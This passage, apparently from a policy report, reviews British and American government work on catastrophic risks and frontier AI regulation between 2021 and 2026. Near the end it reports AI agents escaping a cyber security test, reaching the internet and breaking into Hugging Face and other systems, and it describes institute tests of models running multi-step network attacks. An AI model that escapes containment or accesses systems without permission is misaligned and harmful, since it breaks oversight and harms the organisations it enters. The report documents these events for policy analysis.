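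Hilton, Baylon and Ord had asked for versions of several of these reforms by 2021, so an advocate could fairly say the report vindicated them. But the report also makes their influence harder to detect, because a minister who changed the system after July 2024 could have been responding to the judge's findings or to the memory of Covid-19.

### A longer horizon and a single worst case

Before the pandemic, officials scored each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) by its likelihood over two years. They now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Malicious risks such as cyber-attacks keep the two-year period because those threats change faster.

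The longer period makes a modest difference to the ratings of rare disasters. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has just under a 0.2% chance of happening over two years, which puts it in the lowest of the register's five likelihood bands. Over five years the chance is about 0.5%, which puts it in the second band. A disaster with an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 stays in the lowest band over either period, alongside others a hundred times less likely.

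Officials have changed the worst-case scenarios less. Little in the documents published since December 2025 supports Hilton's view, given that month, that the government seemed to rely on these scenarios less than before. The guide still defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes", and the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) had a similar exclusion. In December 2022 ministers promised to use more than one scenario where that would help. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials were still reviewing the method in July 2026 to see how they might do so, and expected to apply the results from 2027.

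The pandemic scenario has improved a great deal. Officials had based it on influenza, but they now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. The 2026 register gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance within five years, or roughly 1–6% a year, and assumes that up to half the population could fall ill with symptoms.

Since January 2025, officials have also updated the assessment more often, reassessing risks on a rolling basis instead of waiting for a new edition (UK Government, *National Risk Register 2025*, 2025).

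### What the National Risk Register still omits

The latest register, which the government published on 14 July 2026, has 95 entries, eight of them linked scenarios. Officials added seven risks and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. Several of the additions followed recent events. For instance, "digital resilience failure" was added after the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. Hilton and Baylon complained in 2020 that officials gave too much weight to the recent past, and this edition suggests that they still do.

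When Hilton checked the register in 2025, he found no entry for supervolcanoes, for AI as a danger in itself, or for a "self-coup", in which leaders already in office seize powers the law denies them. The additions the government has described do not fill these gaps. The closest is a new entry on interference in the democratic process, but ministers linked it to foreign money and company donations, which are a different problem.

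The public register doesn't cover everything officials worry about, because they withhold some sensitive subjects. It includes nuclear war only as a miscalculation between other countries, while the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) may go further. Officials could have less reason to withhold the risk of a supervolcano eruption.

In February 2026, an MP or peer asked whether the next national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the technology department's own AI risk register already included them, and that the national register mentioned AI as a "chronic risk" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government defines a chronic risk as one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and an acute risk as a distinct event that needs an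 emergency response. Job losses from AI fit the definition of a chronic risk, but a system that escaped its developers' control and attacked computer networks would be an acute risk, and local planners who use the national register would find no scenario for it there.

The UK Government published its first official assessment of medium- and long-term dangers, the *Chronic risks analysis*, on 8 July 2025. It covers 26 risks in seven themes, including biosecurity and technology. Ministers intend to publish another before the next general election, and departments must now show how chronic risks could make sudden emergencies worse. This partly meets the advocates' request for attention to emerging risks. The analysis does not address a supervolcanic eruption, because that would be a sudden event, and the register apparently leaves it out as too unlikely.

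Being listed in the register does not guarantee good preparation either. Severe space weather, one of the dangers in Ord's plan, is listed, but the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that the centre of government did not fully understand how different industries planned to respond to it. Officials had run few exercises to test the plans, so they had a limited idea of their weaknesses. The National Audit Office examines public spending for Parliament and had no stake in the original proposals, so its report is some of the best evidence of how Britain handles a rare risk.

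### Outside challenge

In 2023 ministers promised a process that "readily invites external challenges" to the NSRA. Two years later, Hilton saw no evidence that they had created one. By July 2026 the Cabinet Office was describing panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, that review the risks. The panels' members come from industry, charities, universities and local bodies as well as government.

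Officials have also started to test their own preparations more aggressively. The National Capabilities Assessment is an internal check on whether the government could cope with its worst-case scenarios. In 2026 it included a dedicated red team for the first time, which questioned officials about all 23 capabilities they would need in an emergency. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on the findings, but because the assessment is internal, outsiders cannot independently check how serious they were.

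Hallett wanted a statutory body, but ministers have instead offered a series of independent panels to examine plans for the most serious risks. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme by July 2026. The experts will come from outside government, but the Cabinet Office designed the programme and coordinates much of the work they will judge. Ord's proposed institute, with its own staff and an endowment, would have been more independent.

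### Who answers for a risk, and who pays to reduce it

The Head of Resilience is still Britain's closest equivalent to the Chief Risk Officer that Ord and the Lords committee wanted in 2021. Hilton found that the post had no statutory powers and did not oversee how departments manage risk. Each risk still has a lead department, although the Cabinet Office has strengthened its role in emergencies that affect the whole country.

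In 2025 ministers merged the Cabinet Office team responsible for long-term resilience with the one that manages immediate crises. The result was the COBR Directorate, named after the briefing rooms where ministers meet in an emergency. Planners may learn a lot there from colleagues who have to use their plans. In its first year or so, the directorate helped to handle a drought, three storms, two terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak in Kent, a hantavirus outbreak on a ship and the effects of a war in the Middle East. Ord had feared that such urgent business would crowd out preparation for rarer disasters.

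Other parliamentarians kept asking for someone with more authority. In April 2024 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, called for a Government Chief Risk Officer by 2025 (edie, *MPs slam UK Government’s approach to extreme weather resilience, demand swift action*). The Lords then appointed a National Resilience Committee in January 2026. Its report that November recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a chief resilience officer at the highest civil service grade (Raj (2026), *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*). The committee said existing arrangements lacked the necessary "seniority" (quoted in LBC, *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats such as cyberattacks*). England now has some Chief Resilience Officers, but they work in five local areas, including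 Cumbria and Suffolk.

Two Lords committees, five years apart, asked for much the same official, which is strong evidence that ministers never filled the gap. The second committee also criticised the rest of the system, describing planning as "out of date, underfunded and untested", according to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026). In March a minister had told Parliament that policymakers were "encouraged" to look for linked and compound risks in each update of the NSRA. The committee still found that plans dealt with emergencies one at a time and could fail if, for example, a cyber-attack caused a power cut that left shops empty.

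Most of the committee's examples concerned hostile states, cyber-attacks and imported medicines. Britain makes no antibiotics, for instance, and buys 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin from China. Russia and fragile supply chains have given ministers reasons unrelated to extinction to spend on resilience, as Covid-19 did in 2020.

The advocates had also wanted the Treasury to give the distant future more weight when comparing costs and benefits. Hilton found no public change to the spending rules. When Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, launched the Resilience Action Plan in July 2025, he compared preparation to insurance, saying that everyone needs it but "no one spends their whole income" on it (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 8th July 2025* (2025)). He added that there was no perfectly correct balance between preparing for the worst and paying for everyday services. New spending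 rules would have given officials a way to argue about where that balance should lie.

Ministers have funded work on specific risks. Replying to the Lords in November 2026, the Cabinet Office cited a large home defence exercise planned for 2027 and more than £1 billion of investment in pandemic security, according to London Business News' *‘Britain is dangerously exposed’*. That investment is about twenty times the yearly cost of everything proposed in *Future Proof*, but nothing on record connects it to that document.

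### The Biological Security Strategy

Ministers had promised the Biological Security Strategy for 2022 and published it in June 2023. It aims to make Britain resilient by 2030 to a "spectrum of biological risks", which is closer to what Ord and his colleagues had asked for than the earlier focus on influenza. The Cabinet Office reported in July 2026 that it had made progress on all 15 of the strategy's intended outcomes and would meet its medium-term commitments by 2028. It has also published an approach to biosurveillance, the collection and sharing of data that might reveal an outbreak early.

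That is the government's assessment of its own work. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic simulation in British history, was a better test. Ministries, the devolved governments and local emergency planners took part over three main days. The exercise fulfilled one of Hallett's recommendations, and its first findings contributed to a Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in March 2026. But officials do not plan to publish their full report until winter 2026, so the public has had little chance to learn what went wrong.

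The government has nonetheless done more to carry out its commitments on biosecurity than in any other area. Its strategy has dates, funding and annual reports, and it has completed an exercise. The researchers who pressed for these measures had identified the weakness before Covid-19 proved it, and may have helped to widen the strategy beyond natural outbreaks.

### Hilton scores the parliamentary group again

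In December 2025 Hilton returned to the results that the APPG for Future Generations had claimed in its earlier impact reports. weeatquince, the name under which he posts, gave these new scores:

| Result | Impact | Attribution share | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords committee on risk, and the government's promise to review its risk assessment | Medium, previously high | 50% | 67% |
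| Scottish government's plan for a future generations commissioner | Low, previously medium | 45%, previously 95% | 95%, unchanged |

He lowered his estimate of the first result's impact because the reforms were smaller than he had hoped. He saw noticeable improvement in how officials identify risks, minimal improvement in accountability and none in the spending rules. He gave the group only half the credit because others, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had worked to get the recommendations adopted. He also criticised ministers for making no major effort to prepare households for disasters, but in 2026 they launched a campaign called Be Ready, which advises people to keep at least three days of food, water and medicine.

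Scotland was a bigger disappointment. The Scottish government announced plans for a commissioner in May 2021 and consulted the public in 2023. Respondents favoured requiring public bodies to consider the long term but disagreed about whether a commissioner was needed. Ministers proposed adding the wellbeing of people "now and in the future" to their policy framework, which would encourage officials to look ahead without legally obliging them to. Sarah Boyack, a member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own bill, but Hilton did not expect it to pass before the 2026 election. He more than halved the share of credit he gave the group because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021.

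Hilton deserves credit for publishing lower scores, since he was also writing for the group's funders and had an obvious reason not to. But the attribution and counterfactual columns seem to measure different things. He cut the attribution share for Scotland to reflect work that others did after 2021, yet left the counterfactual share at 95%, which makes sense only for the original announcement. If other organisations have kept the campaign going for four years, they might well have achieved its present modest results without the group.

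Hilton also gave a single score of 67% to two separate British results, the Lords committee and the NSRA review. A high counterfactual share is plausible for the committee, but Covid-19 had already given ministers a strong reason to review the NSRA. The score therefore probably understates the group's effect on the committee and overstates its effect on the review. Hilton could test his estimates by asking the other organisations to score the same reforms.

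Baylon took over the group's secretariat in 2022 and moved its work towards her specialities, defence and scenario planning, including a project with Ukraine's parliament. Hilton now suspects that donors from effective altruism were for a time paying for work that did not closely match their interests. In early 2024 Baylon went to the United States because of a family emergency. The group had no steady funding to hire a replacement, and it lost its registration that March. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025, but its report on long-term policymaking was still unpublished.

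British reform continued during the roughly twenty months when the group did not exist. Hilton had feared that the group's achievements would fade without its attention, and was relieved to find that other organisations had taken over. This shows that by 2024 the reforms no longer depended on the group, whatever it had done to start them.

### RAND's assessment for Congress

At the end of October 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published the assessment that the 2022 law required, written by Willis and colleagues at RAND. RAND already ran a research centre for the department, so the department may have chosen it regardless of RAND president Jason Matheny's interest in existential risk.

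The 236-page assessment examines six dangers: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes (New Space Economy's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*). The law did not name AI, so including it was a choice, though probably an easy one by 2024.

According to the summary that the bookseller Menrva Books (2024) reprints, RAND's researchers described the causes and main uncertainties of each danger, judged whether the risk was likely to change over the next ten years, and looked for ways to reduce it. They estimated its likelihood and consequences only "where feasible". Their pandemic category covered both natural diseases and those made with synthetic biology.

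The evidence for estimates made "where feasible" differs greatly between risks. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date past eruptions, so their estimates can start from how often such events happen. Nobody has such a record for nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers or for a catastrophe caused by AI. The risks also differ in how likely they are to change within ten years. Governments cannot alter how often supervolcanoes erupt, but their decisions about weapons, laboratories and AI could greatly raise or lower the risks from each. Congress had asked for expert estimates of the total risk over 30 years, which would depend most heavily on the least certain figures.

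It was still unusual for a government to commission such an assessment. Britain leaves supervolcanoes out of its register and covers AI in another document, while RAND examined both alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* calls the American law a blueprint for assessing such dangers, but argues that no government yet makes a systematic effort to understand them.

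### The plans and exercise that were to follow

The assessment was only the first of the duties in the law.

| Duty | Deadline | Public result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | 23 December 2023 | Published in October 2024 |
| Add plans for civilians to existing federal emergency plans | None | None found |
| Test those plans in an exercise | One year after adding them | None found |
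| Report to Congress on the exercise | One year after holding it | None found |
| Repeat the assessment | Every ten years | Not yet due |

Officials may have drafted plans without publishing them, since emergency plans often contain sensitive details. But a national exercise would involve many people and be hard to hold without anyone noticing. Most likely, the work stopped, or never got far, after the assessment.

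Political conditions also became less favourable. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of FEMA, the emergency agency responsible for testing the plans, and suggested abolishing it. The same year, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, made deep cuts to the part of the National Intelligence Council that worked on climate and the environment, according to The Center for Climate & Security (2026). She accused that group of pursuing a "political agenda". The 2022 law gave her no role, so the cuts did not breach it, but they left the government with fewer people able to study slow-moving dangers.

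No budget or decision on the public record can be traced to the law or to RAND's findings. The department could pay for a study through its existing research arrangements, but a food stockpile or a network of emergency shelters would have needed a new appropriation, and Congress has not made one.

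## Government action on advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

In 2022 Congress required an assessment of catastrophic risks but funded none of the work that was meant to follow it. Governments did more about AI. By the end of 2023 Britain and the United States had each set up a public institute to test the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier AI, and President Biden had ordered companies to report on how they trained such systems. The British institute has since grown, while President Trump has revoked Biden's order and renamed the American institute. By early December 2026 neither country had a national law on frontier AI, although California and New York had passed state laws.

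### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, British ministers had done little about the promise in their National AI Strategy to take non-aligned AGI seriously. In a white paper of March 2023, they still wanted existing regulators to oversee AI without a new law. In April they announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They described it largely as a way to build British capability in the technology.

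In spring 2023, well-known scientists began to warn the public about AI. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful systems for six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google to speak freely about its dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the three executives in Downing Street six days earlier.

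In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce, which now concentrated on safety. On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also named problems of control and "alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risk. Two years earlier, a British strategy paper had covered that idea in one sentence. The declaration imposed no duties, but Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release.

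### What the British institute can do

The UK AI Security Institute has become one of the largest public bodies of its kind. Critics had expected it to slow innovation or duplicate companies' work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute has about 100 employees, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. The American institute will receive about $10 million this year. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the annual gap is smaller than it looks, but still wide.

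Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would work on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. The new name suggested less concern with the dangers longtermists had emphasised, but staff kept studying how people might lose control of AI. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. This was the clearest spending so far on a problem that ministers had promised in 2021 to take seriously.

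The tests of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 illustrate the institute's technical capacity. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its first findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

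Its researchers used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI system can attack without harming anyone. They gave the system a foothold in the network and measured how far it could get. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network attack in three of ten attempts.

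Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. If they were equally capable, a gap as large as six to three would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The researchers also warned that the results did not show how the models would perform against a company defending itself.

The institute's work on the speed of progress may be more useful to ministers. In November 2025 its staff estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete alone was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 they cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May both new models had exceeded that trend. *Future Proof* had recommended this kind of monitoring in 2021.

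### What it cannot compel

The institute has no power to approve, delay or ban a model, or to require a company to hand one over, report an incident or fix a fault. Companies cooperate under voluntary agreements and may ignore its findings. Before the second AI summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, published *Safety first?*, which argued that this arrangement did not provide enough assurance that AI systems were safe and called for statutory powers.

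In September 2026 the institute's access to new models depended on the US government as well as on the companies. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which cites a Politico report. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, which it had made available only to American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models.

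The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest AI models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list every model, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He was confident that access would continue, but conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any arrangement was, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

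### A British law still missing

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill. On 8 July 2026, Narayan told Parliament only that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

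The strongest demand for a law came from a committee of MPs. *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps. For example, Britain has no official definition of acceptable risk from AI, no duty on companies to report incidents, and no power to halt an unsafe release. The MPs asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, they wanted a new regulator that could demand independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a model's deployment.

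The MPs would keep this regulator separate from the testing institute. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had argued in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that companies and governments trust the testing institute as an independent technical body, and that it could lose that trust if it also enforced the rules. A company might show unfinished work to a tester but hide it from an inspector who could impose a fine. Under the MPs' plan, the institute would remain a tester and the regulator would compel companies to cooperate.

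Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November about a letter in which the institute's officials said AI systems might soon improve themselves without human involvement. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

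Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement on AI that he hopes the G20 countries will make at their November 2027 summit. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. The measures did not include a frontier AI bill. Burnham did promise to pass a cyber security bill, which places duties on hospitals, energy companies, data centres and other possible targets of an attack, but not on the developers of AI models.

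### Biden's order and RAND's part in it

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It covered subjects from civil rights to immigration, but its strictest provision required companies developing frontier models to report to the government. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over industry for national defence.

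The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose systems that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The order gave three examples of such a threat:

- helping people without expertise to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyber-attacks
- evading human control through deception

Officials could not easily measure these dangers in advance, so they used computing power as a substitute. Until the Commerce Department set a better definition, companies had to report any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at full theoretical speed, would take about twelve days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. Probably no model then on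 sale had passed it.

The company had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the finished model from theft, and what its safety tests had found. It did not need a licence, and officials gained no power to stop a release.

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a significant part in drafting the order, including the reporting duty. RAND, then run by Jason Matheny, had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Ben Buchanan, by then Biden's special adviser on AI, had argued in a 2020 paper for CSET that computing power was a key input to AI. The order's computing threshold was a direct application of that idea.

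RAND and Buchanan probably affected the design of the reporting duty more than the decision to issue an order. Biden had already obtained voluntary promises from seven companies in July 2023 to test their models and share information about risks. After ChatGPT, he would have wanted to be seen to act, whoever advised him. Officials who had never worked with these researchers would have been much less likely to think of a duty based on 10²⁶ calculations.

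Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* treats this as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation.

### The renamed federal institute and the June 2026 order

Biden's officials had also created an AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it continued to test AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to it voluntarily, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

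On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and cyber security. Under the order, the National Security Agency would run classified tests of what frontier models could do, and companies could offer their models for government review before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes this as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating models before release. But Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly denies officials any authority to require a licence or permit.

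Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, objected. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a lobbying firm, calls the final order a scaled-back version of that draft, whereas Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two "nearly identical".

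Ten days later the administration showed it would use compulsion when it thought national security was at stake. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's newest models. Anthropic responded by suspending access for all customers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The directive controlled who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to make them safer.

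### The states act first

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first American law aimed specifically at catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have made developers liable for some disasters.

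The Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve particular kinds of failure, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. This threshold is far lower than the one in the federal law of 2022, which concerns harm to civilisation or critical infrastructure, so legislators could support the Californian law without thinking about human extinction.

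New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. New York and California both adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations that Biden's advisers had chosen for his executive order, which has since been revoked.

Trump and his allies have tried to block state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order directed at such laws, and the Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will keep setting the standards companies must meet, though not all of these laws deal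 with catastrophic risk.

### The White House accord and the next Congress

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of protection the companies promised: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. The layers resemble the three lines of defence that Toby Ord had recommended to the British government, but both probably come from ordinary corporate practice.

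The accord is one page long and has no means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to aim to hold each board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors, but will find it harder to learn what the auditors find.

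| American measure | What companies must do | Can the government enforce it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Report training plans, security and test results | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's law, 2025 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Yes, with fines | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes, with fines | Takes effect in January 2027 |
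| Trump's order, June 2026 | Offer models for review if they wish | No | In force |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up controls, audits and a board committee | No | First deadlines at the end of December |

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One would require frontier developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

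Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and normally need 60 votes to pass a bill, and Trump can veto anything that passes.

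Organisations from the earlier period still give advice. In the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), an analyst at CSET suggests that Democrats might benefit from fitting their proposals to Trump's legislative framework of March 2026. That framework covers children's safety, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education, and has little to do with the dangers that led Open Philanthropy to fund CSET.

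### How much the earlier access explains

British advocates already had access to ministers in 2021, and the National AI Strategy included their concern about long-term risks from AI. Ministers announced no significant spending on those risks for the next year and a half, then committed £100 million within five months of ChatGPT's release, although the advocates' arguments had hardly changed. Access alone had not been enough to create an institution. Careers and documents from the earlier period suggest that it had more effect on who worked at the institution eventually created and on the tools they used.

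| Person or text from 2019 to 2022 | Later connection | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung, a co-author of *Future Proof* | The British institute's chief technology officer | Strong for the institute's work, weak for the decision to create it |
| *Future Proof*'s requests for AI monitoring and technical experts in government | Two of the institute's main functions | Moderate, because ChatGPT made both needs obvious |
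| Ben Buchanan's CSET paper on computing power | The threshold in Biden's order | Strong, because he was advising Biden at the time |
| Jason Matheny, founding director of CSET | RAND's reported work on the same order | Fairly strong for the reporting duty, weak for the order as a whole |
| The 2021 promise on non-aligned AGI | The Bletchley declaration's words on alignment | Weak, since scientists and companies were using the same language by 2023 |

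Leung is the clearest link in Britain. She had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute and then at OpenAI, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced her appointment in 2024. The institute needed people who understood both frontier models and public policy. There were very few in 2023, and many of them had trained in the university centres and think tanks that effective altruists funded. A government hiring quickly would have found it hard to avoid hiring from this group.

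Britain would probably have set up some kind of AI body without these advocates, since ministers wanted national capability before they wanted safety tests. That body might have spent its money on building a British competitor to ChatGPT. The advocates' most plausible achievement is therefore the change in the taskforce's purpose between April and September 2023, though the scientists' warnings and Sunak's own interest were also important.

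The scientists' warnings were not fully independent of the network. The Future of Life Institute had organised the March letter, and the Center for AI Safety had received money from Open Philanthropy. But Hinton and Bengio had an authority from decades of research that no think tank could have given them. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, credits this community with raising concerns that American, British and European officials later expressed. He also observes that the letter did nothing to slow development, which its signatories had asked for.

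Companies helped decide what form government action took. They agreed to let the British institute test their models, which allowed it to start work without a law and made a law seem less urgent. They disagreed about binding rules. OpenAI opposed the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, while Anthropic endorsed its successor. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Corporate lobbying is a better explanation for why so many measures are voluntary than for why governments acted at all.

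The best explanation for the events of late 2026 is a series of incidents in which AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a cyber security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. In September, the Australian prime minister revealed that an OpenAI model had gained access to files on a government website, as Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports.

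Such incidents influenced official texts. British MPs cited agents that had broken out of tests and entered government systems as a reason for their proposed bill. In the White House accord, companies promised to stop models from gaining access to technical systems in unintended ways. House Democrats asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies is weaker evidence of this influence. Baker Botts connects the investigation with the summer's breaches, but the investigation covers possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers more generally.

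Burnham's change of mind had more than one cause. In July, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* In late November a cyber-attack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and days later the institute's officials sent him their letter. Burnham said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. The attack made the subject urgent, and the letter explained a further danger, loss of control, which a cyber-attack by people would not have demonstrated. Any effect the advocates of 2021 had on Burnham was indirect, through an institution that some of them had joined.

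American voters had other reasons for concern. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

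### Whether great-power competition limited the movement

Daniel Kalish argues in his William & Mary thesis, *Existential Risk: The AI Safety Movement in the United States and China* (2025), that AI safety advocates failed to gain lasting influence in either country between 2015 and 2024 because their aims conflicted with competition between great powers. He uses the theory of epistemic communities, which Belfield had applied to AI researchers, and accepts that the advocates had many of the qualities such a community needs.

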